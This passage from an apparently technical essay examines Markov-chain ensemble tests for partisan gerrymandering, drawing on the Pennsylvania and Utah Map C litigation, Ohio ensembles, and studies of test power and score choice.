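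Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2019), in *Understanding Our Markov Chain Significance Test*, replied that the Florida examples show only that their test differs from another class of tests, which they say Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo prefer. They say they had emphasized this difference from the start, and the 2017 paper supports them. It acknowledges that the method can't determine how many seats each party should win under a typical Pennsylvania map, because the walk has not mixed. It also illustrates a local outlier whose surroundings don't show whether its score is unusual overall.

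Their test does support a claim about all permitted plans, but the claim concerns fragility rather than the score itself. The theorem covers the Florida example, where the map's score of 0.16 is typical overall but near the top among the maps reachable from it, a position few maps can have. The definition of an (ε, α)-outlier makes this global claim explicit by ranking a plan's fragility against that of every other permitted plan. Two maps with the same mean–median score can therefore get different verdicts, because one may lie among many maps with similar scores while the other loses its advantage after small changes to its borders.

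A local test can be used when no representative sample can be drawn because its p-value, unlike a global test's, is valid however little of the space the walk covers. The two tests converge as the walk gets longer. Chikina and colleagues prove that once a walk is much longer than its mixing time, a plan whose score is in the most extreme fraction ε of all permitted plans will almost certainly be in the most extreme 2ε of the walk. Pennsylvania's walk was not long enough for this result to apply, since several districts were still near their original positions after a trillion steps.

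In *Rejoinder to “Understanding our Markov Chain Significance Test”*, Cho and Rubinstein-Salzedo say that they neither reject the test as a measure of gerrymandering nor prefer another. Their concern is that judges, who decide what counts as a legal test, must understand what a proposed test measures. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how Pegden described the result. The phrase "outlier with respect to partisan bias" among all possible maps suggests that few permitted maps have a bias as large as the enacted map's, which the theorem does not establish. Elsewhere, Pegden's report correctly explains that the analysis tests whether the bias is fragile. A judge who read only the main conclusion could easily have missed the difference.

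Pennsylvania's enacted map was extremely fragile. Small random changes quickly removed much of its Republican advantage, and further changes almost never restored it. Under three of the four compactness rules in the 2017 paper, the walk never found a map with as large a variance in vote shares as the enacted map after its first 64 steps, although it continued for more than a trillion. In the runs for the court, Pegden's measure of partisan bias fell by half or more.

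## Does the choice of constraints change the verdict?

Pegden tested Pennsylvania's map under eight sets of constraints and reached the same conclusion each time. Constraints made far more difference in Utah in 2025, where both sides of a lawsuit used ensembles to judge a new congressional map. Maps without a Democratic-leaning district made up 0.07% of one ensemble and about 55% of another.

Utah has four congressional districts. Its Democrats are a minority concentrated in the north of Salt Lake County, numerous enough for a majority in one reasonably shaped district but not in two. A mapmaker who wants Republicans to win all four seats therefore has to crack this group by running a district border through it. A map can thus be scored simply by whether it has a Democratic-leaning district.

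In 2018 Utah's voters passed Proposition 4, which bans maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party and ranks the criteria that mapmakers must follow. Equal population and federal law come first. Mapmakers must then divide as few cities and towns as possible, then as few counties as possible, and after that make districts compact, contiguous and easy to travel across. Local communities, natural features and the borders of other kinds of district rank lowest.

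The Republican-controlled Legislature replaced most of these rules in 2020 with a weaker law, S.B. 200. The Legislature's 2021 map split Salt Lake County among all four districts, and Republicans won every seat in 2022 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026). In August 2025, state trial judge Dianna Gibson restored Proposition 4 and blocked that map. The Legislature adopted a replacement, Map C, on October 6. The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs challenged it, and Gibson examined the rival ensembles in detail in *Ruling and Order* (2025).

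### Four baselines for one state

Jowei Chen, co-author of the study of unintentional gerrymandering, built an ensemble for the plaintiffs. Sean Trende, an elections analyst who had drawn Map C for the Legislature, used two ensembles of his own and a third from the ALARM project. That project, a group of political scientists affiliated with Harvard, had published its ensemble in 2021. Michael Barber, who had worked for the Republicans in the Pennsylvania House dispute, built another for the Legislature. The table leaves out Trende's second ensemble, which added geographical restrictions.

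| Ensemble | Maps | Treatment of counties | Maps with no Democratic-leaning district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 10,000 | Three divisions in every map, the fewest possible | 7 (0.07%) |
| ALARM | 6,000 | Followed S.B. 200, not Proposition 4 | 3,277 (about 55%) |
| Trende, "Base" | 100,000 | No limit on dividing at least five counties | 39,601 (about 40%) |
| Barber | 50,000 | No limit on dividing Salt Lake County | About half |

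Map C has no Democratic-leaning district. If the maps are treated as independent draws, its rank p-value on this score is 8/10,001, or 0.0008, in Chen's ensemble and about 0.40 in Trende's. Both ensembles cover the same voters, so the difference comes from how each one represents the rules.

ALARM's maps followed S.B. 200, the law that Gibson had struck down. Unlike Proposition 4, S.B. 200 called for preserving the cores of earlier districts, among other things. Such a rule can carry any aims that shaped the old districts into the new maps. Gibson rejected the ensemble because it followed the wrong law, but did not establish how much of the 55% came from this rule.

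Trende's Base ensemble departed from Proposition 4 in several ways, with different effects. His software, ALARM's founders' public package redist, can assign only whole precincts to districts. In most of his maps, the districts' deviations from equal population added up to between 5,500 and 25,000 people. Chen's program could split precincts and reached exact equality. Gibson faulted Trende for the deviations, but they are unlikely to explain much of the gap, since they were below 1% of the state's population and Tapp and colleagues found that tolerances of this size hardly affect seat counts.

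Contiguity explains a little more. Trende's report described all the maps as contiguous, yet nearly half of the Base maps contained a district in separate pieces. A spanning tree sampler produces districts that are connected in its graph, so the fault probably lay in the graph. For example, a single node can represent a precinct that is itself in separate pieces. The share of maps with no Democratic-leaning district rose from 34.5% when every district was contiguous to 75% when none was. But discarding every map with a noncontiguous district would lower the overall share only from 39.6% to 34.5%.

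The treatment of counties mattered more. Trende wrote in his report that each county could be divided only once, but the code ignored the borders of several counties, including Salt Lake, Utah, Davis, Weber and Summit. Maps in the Base ensemble most often had eight county divisions, while every one of Chen's maps had three. Chen testified that when a program disregards county borders, it mixes voters from different counties until each district resembles the state as a whole. In Utah, such a district is safely Republican. Within Trende's own ensemble, maps with more county divisions were less likely to contain a Democratic-leaning district.

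### Leaving one county out of the rule

Barber reported that the program minimized county splits, but had removed Salt Lake County from the program's definition of a county, and later called this intentional. A possible reason is that the county has too many people for one district, so every map must divide it at least once. But the exemption also meant that the program didn't penalize further divisions of Salt Lake County, while it still penalized dividing any of the other 28 counties. The program therefore pushed district borders into Salt Lake County. It split the county among four districts in 63.6% of the maps and among three in 34.4%. Fewer than 2% of the maps used only two, the minimum that equal population requires.

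The sampler used no election results, so a check of its inputs for partisan data would have found nothing. Exempting Salt Lake County still had a partisan effect, because Utah's Democrats are concentrated there. Barber acknowledged under cross-examination that he knew this. Each unnecessary division of the county made cracking more likely, and about half the maps in the ensemble had four Republican-leaning districts.

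Barber's sample of 50,000 maps also contained only 14,668 distinct maps. Of these, 8,371 appeared once, and the other 6,297 appeared 6.6 times on average, including one that appeared 113 times in a row.

Barber defended the repeats as extra weight for maps that met the criteria well. A Metropolis–Hastings walk can repeat maps for that reason, but long runs of one map also mean that the sampler was hardly moving. Barber's population limit, which allowed deviations of only 0.1%, was a likely cause. Trende, testifying for the same side, said that limits below 1% leave redist too few ways to combine whole precincts and do not produce a valid comparison set.

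### Were Chen's constraints too strict?

Chen's baseline is open to the opposite criticism, that its constraints are too strict. Proposition 4 requires mapmakers to follow its criteria "to the greatest extent practicable", and Chen read this as requiring the minimum number of county divisions in every map. The Legislature argued that Proposition 4's ranking of the criteria still left it free to balance competing interests. If that is right, a map drawn in good faith with one or two extra divisions could look like an outlier only because Chen's ensemble contains no maps like it. Trende said Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking" when they drew districts, and Barber objected that the maps kept producing a district in northern Salt Lake County.

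Chen attributed that district to the rules. Draper and Bluffdale, two cities in the south of Salt Lake County, extend into Utah County. A program that avoids dividing cities will therefore tend to join southern Salt Lake County to Utah County, which leaves northern Salt Lake County together. The program also avoided districts whose parts touch only across the Great Salt Lake, which also made that district more likely. Gibson accepted this explanation.

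A smaller amount of political information may also have entered Chen's ensemble. The ensemble respected, where possible, about 590 local communities that a state commission had identified from public submissions, and a few of those submissions mentioned a neighbourhood's politics. Gibson found no reason to think this had affected the maps. Experts on both sides agreed that respecting these communities ranked too low among the criteria to make much difference.

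A fairer comparison does not depend on Chen's strict reading. Chen kept only the maps in Trende's ensembles that had no more county divisions than Map C, which has four. Map C failed Trende's own test against these maps, because the Republican share in its least Republican district fell outside the middle 95% of the ensemble. On a broader score that used all four districts, it failed even when Chen kept maps with up to six divisions. This is stronger evidence against Map C than its rank among Chen's maps, because it comes from the Legislature's own ensembles and allows the extra county division that the Legislature had chosen. The remaining maps still had the other flaws in Trende's ensembles, but Gibson found that less compact and less contiguous maps in the ensembles were more Republican, so those flaws probably helped Map C.

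An edited version of Map C supports the same conclusion. Kassra Oskooii, another of the plaintiffs' experts, started from Map C and removed its unnecessary divisions of cities and counties, using software that contained no partisan data. His map, Map 2, left about 85% of the population in the same districts. The Republican share in the least Republican district fell from 56.1% to about 47%. Many other edits could have removed the same divisions, so this one example does not establish a typical effect, but it shows how strongly city and county lines can affect the score in Utah.

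### S.B. 1011, an ensemble test written into law

On the day the Legislature adopted Map C, it also passed a law that told courts how to test such maps. Utah State Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), known as S.B. 1011, requires an ensemble of at least 4,000 maps generated by sequential Monte Carlo. Its score is the ranked marginal deviation, or RMD. The analyst ranks each map's districts by one party's vote share and averages the shares at each rank across the ensemble. For a map with k districts,

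RMD = √[((v₁ − m₁)² + (v₂ − m₂)² + … + (vₖ − mₖ)²) / k]

Here vᵢ is the party's share in the map's district of rank i, and mᵢ is the ensemble average at that rank. A map fails if its RMD is larger than that of 95% of the maps in the ensemble. The North Carolina study used a similar distance. RMD does not record which party gains, so a map that is unusually good for the minority party can fail too.

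This is a reasonable test by itself, although it would flag about 5% of neutral maps. S.B. 1011 added a second comparison, made after removing every map that fails a "partisan bias" test. That test simulates a tied statewide election by shifting the same number of percentage points from one party to the other in every district, until each has 50% of the statewide vote. In a state with four seats, a map passes only if each party would then win exactly two.

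Suppose Democrats have 36% of the vote and turnout is equal across districts. A tie then requires a shift of 14 points. The table shows the Democratic share in each district under two invented maps, one that keeps a city's Democrats together and one that splits them among districts.

| Map and election | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | Democratic seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
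| City together, actual vote | 56% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 1 |
| City together, imagined tie | 70% | 46% | 44% | 40% | 1 |
| City cracked, actual vote | 44% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 0 |
| City cracked, imagined tie | 58% | 52% | 48% | 42% | 2 |

The map that gives Democrats a seat fails, supposedly because it is biased against them, while the map that gives them none passes. Scholars call this the Utah paradox. S.B. 1011 also included a mean–median test with a limit of 2 points, which gives the same results here. The first map fails because its mean is 36% and its median is 31%, and the cracked map passes because both are 36%.

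RMD gives the opposite answer if the ensemble consists mostly of maps like the first. If the ensemble averages equal that map's shares, the cracked map deviates from them by −12, 6, 4 and 2 points, and its RMD is √(200/4), or about 7.1 points. Removing maps that fail the partisan bias test can reverse this result by changing the averages. Gibson's figures show how the removal affected the real ensembles.

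| Ensemble | No Democratic-leaning district, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.07% | 55% (6 of 11 maps) |
| ALARM | 55% | 96% |
| Trende, "Base" | 40% | 84% |
| Barber | About half | 93.5% |

Only 11 of Chen's 10,000 maps would remain. That is too few for a 95% cutoff, because a twelfth map drawn from the same source would have a 1/12 chance of having the largest RMD, or about 8%, which is above the 5% that the cutoff allows. The removal also worked against Proposition 4's other criteria, because the maps in Trende's ensembles that divided fewer counties, had more compact districts or had fewer broken districts were more likely to fail the partisan bias test.

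The problem was well known. Andrew Gelman and Gary King, who developed the measure, had limited it to competitive electoral systems, but Republicans in Utah have won nearly every recent statewide race by more than 20 points. Jonathan Katz, an authority on the measure who testified for the Legislature, had acknowledged in print that Republican lawmakers in Utah would prefer it. The Legislature applied the test only to congressional maps, and according to Gibson, its own legislative maps would all have failed.

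### The Legislature's case and the ruling

The Utah State Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* described S.B. 1011 as a good-faith effort to define vague terms. Proposition 4 calls for "the best available data and scientific and statistical methods" without naming any. Gibson had ruled in August that the Legislature retained discretion to choose them, and the plaintiffs had not challenged this. The Legislature added that its experts had used credible, industry-leading methods and that the plaintiffs' maps were the real partisan outliers. By the tests the Legislature had chosen, its claim about the maps was partly true. The plaintiffs' Map 1 failed both the partisan bias and mean–median tests. Their Map 2 passed the first but narrowly failed the second, and it also failed the RMD test in Chen's ensemble.

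The Legislature was right that someone has to choose the tests and that a definite test is better than a vague standard. But it chose its test already knowing how its proposed maps would score. A bill requiring the partisan bias test appeared at the same committee meeting as the Legislature's five candidate maps, and Trende told the committee that all five had passed. A test chosen this way provides little protection against a hidden objective, even if the people who chose it believed it was a good test.

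On November 10, 2025, Gibson blocked S.B. 1011 and Map C and ordered the state to use Map 1. She concluded that S.B. 1011 would in practice require the favouritism that voters had banned. She called Chen's ensemble the only reliable one and Map C an extreme outlier. Map C's RMD was higher than those of 99.99% of Chen's maps, so it failed the Legislature's own measure when compared with that ensemble. She also relied on evidence beyond the ensembles, including the party data Trende had on screen while drawing Map C.

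The ruling is best read with some caution, as a judge's acceptance of one side's technical case after a two-day hearing. Much of its wording comes from League of Women Voters of Utah's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, though Gibson softened some of its criticism of the Legislature's experts. Map 1 is also one of Chen's simulated maps with minor changes, so its ordinary rank in Chen's ensemble is not independent evidence that it is neutral. The comparison with Trende's filtered maps is stronger evidence than the judge's endorsement because other analysts can repeat it.

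No higher court has reviewed the choice of ensemble. The Legislature did not appeal the November ruling within the 30 days allowed, according to a February court filing by the plaintiffs' lawyers (Reymann, 2026). It later appealed the August decision, but the Utah Supreme Court dismissed that appeal for lack of jurisdiction on February 20, 2026, according to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court declines Legislature's request to block new congressional map*. Three days later, a federal court declined to block Map 1. Its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, 2026) addressed whether a state court may impose a congressional map and how close the election was, not the statistics.

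Utah voted under Map 1 in November 2026, and Democrats won one seat. They would have won two under the Legislature's alternative, according to *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat* (Schott, 2026). *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats* (Roth, 2026) also suggests that the change of map limited Republican losses. This doesn't show that the Legislature's map was neutral, because a cracked minority wins nothing in an ordinary year but can win several seats after a large swing. In the invented example, a 13-point swing gives Democrats two seats if the city is cracked but only one if it is kept whole.

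The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that a case about special three-judge panels will determine where courts hear future attempts to overturn the ban on gerrymandering, according to Gehrke (2026) in *A new Supreme Court justice signed the petition to repeal Prop 4*. The Utah Supreme Court heard arguments in October, and Gehrke reported on December 3 that its ruling was still pending.

### Ohio under four sets of constraints

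Changing the constraints made little difference to the verdict in Ohio. Herschlag and colleagues tested the congressional maps that the state adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2025. Ohio's constitution lets mapmakers decide how hard to try to avoid splitting smaller places. The state had never stated its policy on this, so the researchers inferred it from the maps.

They began with an ensemble that met the constitution's requirements and kept much of Columbus together. Its maps were about as compact as the official ones, but each divided at least ten cities and villages, whereas the official maps divided at most eight. The researchers concluded that the mapmakers had also tried to keep cities and villages whole across the state. The two earlier maps appeared to protect townships as well, but the 2025 map did not. The researchers built three more ensembles to reflect these findings.

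| Ensemble | Places it tries to keep whole | Weight on links within cities and villages | Weight on links within townships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Columbus | 5 (Columbus only) | 1 |
| Tuned to the 2025 map | All cities and villages | 10 | 1 |
| Tuned to the 2021 and 2022 maps | Cities, villages and townships | 10 | 5 |
| High preservation | Cities, villages and townships | 20 | 5 |

The last three ensembles extended the penalty for Columbus residents left outside the city's main district to every city and village. The high-preservation ensemble used the largest penalty and also applied it to townships. Each ensemble held 20,000 maps from four independent walks, which agreed closely, with R-hat never above 1.02.

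The official maps were outliers in the ensemble tuned to the 2025 map. One score compared how many seats each party would win with the same share of the vote. If Democrats win a certain number of seats with 53% of the vote, for example, a symmetric map gives Republicans the same number when they have 53%. The researchers measured the gap for winning shares between 50% and 55% and averaged it over 31 elections. Only 4 of the 20,000 maps were less symmetric than the 2025 map, compared with 16 for the 2022 map and 383 for the 2021 map. The corresponding rank p-values are about 0.0002, 0.0008 and 0.019, so a 1% cutoff would not flag the 2021 map on this score.

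Another score, designed to detect cracking, measured the share of the state's Republican voters who lived in the third-, fourth- and fifth-most Democratic districts, where extra Republicans could turn a narrow Democratic seat into a Republican one. In every election before 2026, the 2025 map had a higher share than 99% of the ensemble.

Herschlag and colleagues found very little variation in electoral outcomes between the ensembles tuned to the official maps and the one that kept more cities and townships whole. The official maps were outliers on many scores in all three ensembles, so an effort to keep cities and townships whole can't explain the Republican advantage. The maps that kept more of them whole show that the state could have divided fewer places, kept districts equally compact, and produced a more balanced result.

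Ohio's 2026 election resembled Utah's. The 2025 map appears designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but a strong swing toward Democrats gave them eight seats and Republicans seven. Democrats won 54.2% of the estimated votes for governor. With those votes, the map would give them ten seats, one more than the most common result in the ensemble.

Inferring constraints from the map under suspicion is risky. If a partisan aim led the mapmakers to divide certain cities, an ensemble tuned to match those divisions may reproduce part of that aim and make the map look more ordinary. Herschlag and colleagues accepted this risk to compare maps with similar policies. Otherwise, a difference in partisan results might only reflect a different view of how much city lines matter. The high-preservation ensemble guards against the risk because it does not copy the number of divisions in the official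 maps.

The ensembles agree, but they cover a limited range of choices. All of them keep the same five cities whole, follow the same county rules and use weighted spanning trees. None accounts for whether a map puts two incumbents in one district or protects districts where minority voters can elect their preferred candidates. The researchers left out minority protections because a recent Supreme Court decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, had weakened the relevant law. They also note evidence from an earlier expert report that changing how strongly an ensemble keeps cities and townships whole can alter its partisan balance. The result for Ohio may therefore not apply to other states.

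### How a constraint carries the objective into the baseline

The disputed constraints were more closely tied to the score in Utah than in Ohio. In Utah, one group of voters in one county determined whether Democrats had a seat, so a rule about that county came close to deciding the seat. Ohio has 15 districts and Democratic voters in several cities. Every ensemble kept Cleveland, Cincinnati, Akron, Dayton and Toledo whole and was designed to keep much of Columbus together. The remaining choices mostly concerned smaller places that tend to favour neither party.

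A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let X be the score of a map in an ensemble, and suppose that an analyst adds a constraint by giving each map a weight w. A soft constraint can use any positive weight, while a hard constraint uses 1 for maps that pass and 0 for the rest. Then

new average of X = old average of X + covariance(X, w) / average of w

In Trende's Base ensemble, let X be 1 for a map without a Democratic-leaning district and 0 for a map with one, so that the average of X is 0.396. Of the 100,000 maps, 40,877 pass the partisan bias test, so the average weight is 0.4088. The covariance is 0.1796 because 34,143 maps both pass and have no Democratic-leaning district, compared with the 16,188 expected if the two were unrelated. The new average is therefore 0.396 + 0.1796/0.4088, or 0.835. If passing the test had been unrelated to X, the average would have stayed at 0.396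 however many maps the test removed.

A constraint that correlates with the suspected objective can build that objective into the baseline, even if it never mentions the objective and the person who wrote it did not intend this. The actual plan then looks ordinary because the ensemble contains many others like it. Conversely, a constraint that works against the objective, and is stricter than the maker's real obligations, can make a plan look like an outlier even when the maker is honest.

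An analyst can't solve the problem by removing every constraint that correlates with the score. Proposition 4's county rule also correlates with the score in Utah, because keeping counties whole tends to keep Democrats together, but a baseline without it would compare Map C with maps that the law forbids. An analyst has to ask where a constraint came from and whether it has a reason apart from its effect on the score. Utah's voters adopted the county rule seven years before Map C existed, and it applies to every county. The exemption for Salt Lake County appeared only in an expert's code, during a lawsuit about that county's voters. It is harder to decide whether a baseline should include goals that the law permits but doesn't require, and that question bears on intent.

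### Safeguards and their limits

Analysts can fix the constraints before anyone computes a score. Trende did not do this with his second ensemble. He consulted partisan data while refining its geographical restrictions, to see what effect they would have. Even an analyst who means to be neutral may stop adjusting the rules when the result looks right. Fixing the law in advance isn't enough, though. Proposition 4 had been in writing since 2018, and the experts still disagreed about how to code "the greatest extent practicable". The code has to be fixed in advance too, ideally before the maker produces the plan. But a maker who knows the exact test can search for a plan that barely passes it.

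Shared code lets others check whether an expert's description is accurate. Trende's and Barber's reports both described limits on county divisions that their programs did not fully apply, and the discrepancies came out when the other side examined the work. Chen's program is proprietary, but Chen gave it to the other experts, who, Gibson notes, identified no errors in it. Herschlag and colleagues published their scripts for Ohio and disclosed that a quirk in them had changed the weight on links across county lines from the intended 1/50 to between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the ensemble. They found that the precise weight made little difference. Publishing code does not settle which constraints are right, and a questionable choice can still go unnoticed if nobody reads the code.

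Several ensembles can show how much the verdict depends on disputed choices, but only if the analyst can tell why they differ. A majority vote among Utah's ensembles would have been misleading, because most of those in which Map C looked ordinary had a weak county rule or none, and three came from the same software. Analysts learn more by changing one constraint at a time, or by filtering an existing ensemble as Chen did with Trende's. Filtering takes little work, but a strict filter may leave too few maps to support a p-value, as when only 11 survived S.B. 1011. Both methods test only the constraints that someone thought to vary. If the maker followed a legitimate rule that no analyst knew about, every ensemble will omit it, and their agreement will make the verdict look more certain than it is.

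## How often does the test catch a hidden objective, and how much can be gained without being caught?

The maps in the cases so far went to court because people already suspected them, so their failures are weak evidence of how many hidden objectives the test misses. That depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it flags a plan shaped by a hidden objective. A low false alarm rate, the probability that the test flags a neutral plan, doesn't guarantee high power, because a test that never flagged anything would have no false alarms and no power.

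Suppose that a hidden objective shaped 200 of 1,000 plans, and that a test has a false alarm rate of 1% and a power of 10%. The test flags about 20 of the 200 plans and 8 of the other 800, so most of the plans it flags were shaped by a hidden objective. But so were 180 of the 972 plans that pass, or 18.5%. This is barely below the 20% among all the plans, so passing is almost no evidence that a plan had no hidden objective. With a power of 90%, only 2.5% of the plans that pass would have been shaped by one.

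Power depends on how far the objective moves the score. If neutral scores follow a bell curve and the objective shifts the score by d standard deviations, a test that flags the top 1% has

power = P(Z > 2.33 − d)

where Z is a standard normal variable. A shift of 1 standard deviation gives a power of 9%, a shift of 2 gives 37%, 3 gives 75% and 4 gives 95%. These figures assume that the score measures the objective itself. If the two have a correlation of only 0.5, a 3-standard-deviation shift in the objective moves the score by 1.5 on average, and the power drops from 75% to 20%.

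### Deliberately biased maps of North Carolina

Clark and colleagues measured the power of the many-walk version of the local outlier test on maps they had deliberately biased. To make these maps, they started from North Carolina's 13-district 2020 congressional map and ran ReCom for 50,000 steps, using two methods to raise a chosen score. Hill climbing accepts every proposal that raises the score, and accepts the others with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. The short-burst method takes five ordinary ReCom steps, picks the highest-scoring of the five maps, and starts again from there.

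The researchers did this for five scores and both parties, using votes from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. They drew 100 maps from each biased collection and tested each map with 32 Flip walks of 200,000 steps, setting ε at 0.001 and α at 0.05. By the test's formula, a map then fails only if its score is in the most extreme 0.1% on at least 16 of the 32 walks. On maps from neutral walks, the false alarm rate was 2% for the efficiency gap and zero for the other scores.

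| Score | What it measures | Share of biased maps detected |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan Gini | Difference between the seats each party would win with the same vote share, averaged over all vote shares | 98% |
| Efficiency gap | Difference between the parties' wasted votes, as a share of all votes | 76% |
| Mean–median | Difference between the median and mean district vote shares | 62% |
| Safe seats | Number of districts that a party is very unlikely to lose | 10% |
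| Partisan bias | Share of seats above half that a party would win in a tied election | 0.5% |

A wasted vote is any vote for a loser, or any vote for a winner beyond half the district's total. In the first section's example of packing, party A wastes 210 votes and party B wastes 40, so the efficiency gap is 170/500, or 34%.

The choice of score mattered far more than anything else. Average power was 52% for maps biased towards Democrats and 49% for maps biased towards Republicans. It was 52% with the 2012 votes and 47% with the 2016 votes. Changing ε between 0.001 and 0.005 made no significant difference, but values below 0.001 reduced power sharply, often to nearly zero.

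The researchers tested how walk length affects power on one collection of maps, those with a pro-Democratic efficiency gap under the 2012 votes. Power levelled off at about 79% and fell only when the walks were very short, at around 1,000 steps. They conclude that about 248 steps would work as well as 200,000, but this looks like a units error, because they had divided the step counts by 1,000 before fitting their curve. A walk also needs at least 1,000 steps for an ε of 0.001 to be usable.

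The two scores with the lowest power can take only a few values, so they produce many ties on a walk. Pegden avoided seat counts in Pennsylvania because of this problem. With partisan bias as the score, the test caught a tenth as many maps as flagging 5% of maps at random would have.

Each score had its own set of biased maps, and some sets may have been more extreme than others, so the five rates don't strictly rank the scores. Clark and colleagues warn that their maps are substantially more biased than real gerrymanders. With the 2016 votes, the efficiency gap reached at least 25% in favour of either party, while the score's inventors suggested 8% as a warning level. The test would probably catch a smaller share of mapmakers with more modest aims.

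Results for the local test do not directly apply to a comparison with a representative ensemble. *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts* (2020) expresses confidence that such an ensemble would expose extreme plans found by optimization. This is plausible, because a seat count that stays the same for thousands of Flip steps may still be very rare among neutral maps. But it applies only to extreme plans, and only if the auditor scores plans on a measure that reflects the hidden objective.

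### When the score misses the objective

Clark and colleagues tested each map with the same score they had used to bias it. An auditor usually has to guess the maker's objective, and a test based on a poor guess can miss a great deal. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, used short bursts to search for maps that won one party as many seats as possible while keeping a common measure of fairness within fixed bounds. They covered three chambers in each of six states. The table shows some of the results for Republicans.

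| Map | Seats | Most Republican seats found, no limit | Efficiency gap within 8% | Mean–median within 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Congress | 13 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Pennsylvania, Congress | 18 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Texas, Congress | 36 | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Oregon, Senate | 30 | 22 | 16 | 22 |

In each of these cases, limiting the efficiency gap reduced the mapmaker's maximum by several seats, while limiting the mean–median score did not reduce it at all. Across all 18 maps and both parties, the mean–median limit reduced the maximum only once, by one seat. Limiting several scores together does not always help either. For Pennsylvania's state Senate, the researchers found maps that kept all four of the scores they studied within bounds and still gave Democrats 27 of 50 seats, the most they could reach with no limits.

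*Bounds and Bugs* (2024) also examined 18 maps in six states and found that more extreme values of mean–median and partisan bias were not associated with more extreme numbers of seats. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) produced many thousands of maps for which scores of this type indicate the wrong party as the gerrymanderer, as happened in the Utah paradox. The 62% detection rate for mean–median is therefore a poor guide to the chance of catching a mapmaker who wants seats, since a map can give a party the maximum number of seats without an unusual mean–median score.

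Ratliff and colleagues recommend comparing a map with an ensemble instead of setting fixed bounds, but even then they would drop the mean–median score. In their ensembles, the other three scores performed much like a simple count of seats. A partisan mapmaker usually wants seats, which is a problem for the local test because it handles seat counts badly.

### The data behind the score

Even a well-chosen score depends on estimates. In *Models, Race, and the Law* (2021), Duchin and Spencer examined a study by Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos that compared state House maps with ensembles drawn without racial data. Chen and Stephanopoulos scored each map by its number of minority opportunity districts, which they defined as districts that Barack Obama won in 2012 with more votes from minority voters than from white voters. Ballots are secret, so they had to estimate how each group voted.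 They used ecological inference, a family of methods that compares the racial makeup of small areas with their election results.

Chen and Stephanopoulos counted 46 opportunity districts in the map of Texas's 150-seat House. Duchin and Spencer kept the definition and the software but changed four settings:

- whether to estimate voting patterns county by county or for the whole state;
- whether to count all adults or only adult citizens;
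- whether to estimate turnout and candidate choice in one stage or two;
- how to treat precincts that recorded more votes than eligible people.

The count for the same map ranged from 34 to 51. Part of this variation comes from the strict cutoff in the definition. A district counts in full if minority voters cast an estimated 50.1% of Obama's votes there, but not at all if they cast 49.9%. Rerunning the original code on the original data also changed the results slightly, because the estimation method uses random numbers.

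An error of this kind would be harmless if it moved the enacted map and the ensemble by the same amount, as Chen and Stephanopoulos had argued. Duchin and Spencer checked this on two million alternative maps and found that the ensemble and the enacted map moved by different amounts. The settings could therefore change the map's rank as well as its score. Duchin and Spencer favour the settings that gave 51, which also fitted the recent record of which districts had elected minority voters' preferred candidates. An auditor can compare a score with known outcomes in this way before looking at any ensemble.

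The choice of election can reverse the test's result even when the vote counts are undisputed. New Hampshire is a good example because its voters often split their tickets. In 2020 they re-elected a Republican governor by more than 30 points and chose Joe Biden for president by 7. *Free Elections in the Free State* applies eight elections for president and governor to the state's maps for its five-seat Executive Council and its 24-seat Senate.

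In close elections, both enacted maps gave Republicans more seats than most of the ensemble did. In landslides, that advantage disappeared or turned into a Democratic one. This happens with the Executive Council map because it packs Democratic voters from Hanover, Keene and Concord into one district. The packing helps Republicans win the other districts when the state is evenly divided. But the packed district is so Democratic that it would have stayed Democratic even in the 2020 governor's race, when a more even map might have given Republicans every seat. An auditor who used only that race could have concluded that the map favoured Democrats.

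Here too, the result depended on which score was used. On the mean–median score, the Executive Council map favoured Republicans in all eight elections, while the efficiency gap changed direction with the size of the victory. The Council findings are also more reliable than the Senate findings, because Council runs from different starting maps agreed closely, with average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances below 0.01. For some Senate districts, the average distance was as high as 0.16.

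Ohio's 2025 map had a similar reversal. It gives Democrats only three seats with the 2018 votes for governor, but with the 2026 votes for US Senate, Herschlag and colleagues found that all three of the state's recent maps give Democrats eight seats, the most common result in the ensemble. An audit that relied only on the Senate race would have cleared all three maps. Using many elections guards against this, but an average can still hide an advantage that appears only in close races. The auditor should look at close elections separately, and choose them before seeing the results.

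### What a maker who knows the cutoff can gain

The test's power also depends on how the maker responds to it. Suppose a plan passes if its score falls in the central 95% of the ensemble, and the scores follow a bell curve. The limits are then 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the average. A maker who knows this can choose a plan just inside the limit and gain almost 1.96 standard deviations over the average neutral plan with no risk of failing, so the test has zero power against this maker.

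How much a mapmaker can gain without being caught depends on how much neutral plans vary. When Herschlag, Kang and colleagues applied North Carolina's 2016 votes to their ensemble, Democrats won an average of 4.83 seats, with a standard deviation of 0.69. This puts the limit about 1.36 seats below the average. Since seats are whole numbers, a map with four Democratic seats passes, while a map with three is in the lowest 1.1% and fails. A mapmaker who knew the rule could therefore have taken about 0.8 of a seat from the Democrats without being caught. The enacted map took about 1.8, so the rule would have reduced the Republican advantage by one seat without eliminating it.

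A stricter standard of proof lets the maker gain more without being caught. If the central 99% of neutral plans pass, the maker can gain up to 2.58 standard deviations, and if the central 99.9% pass, up to 3.29. Narrowing the range to 90% reduces the maximum gain to 1.64 but flags one neutral plan in ten. Tighter stated constraints also reduce the gain, because they reduce the standard deviation.

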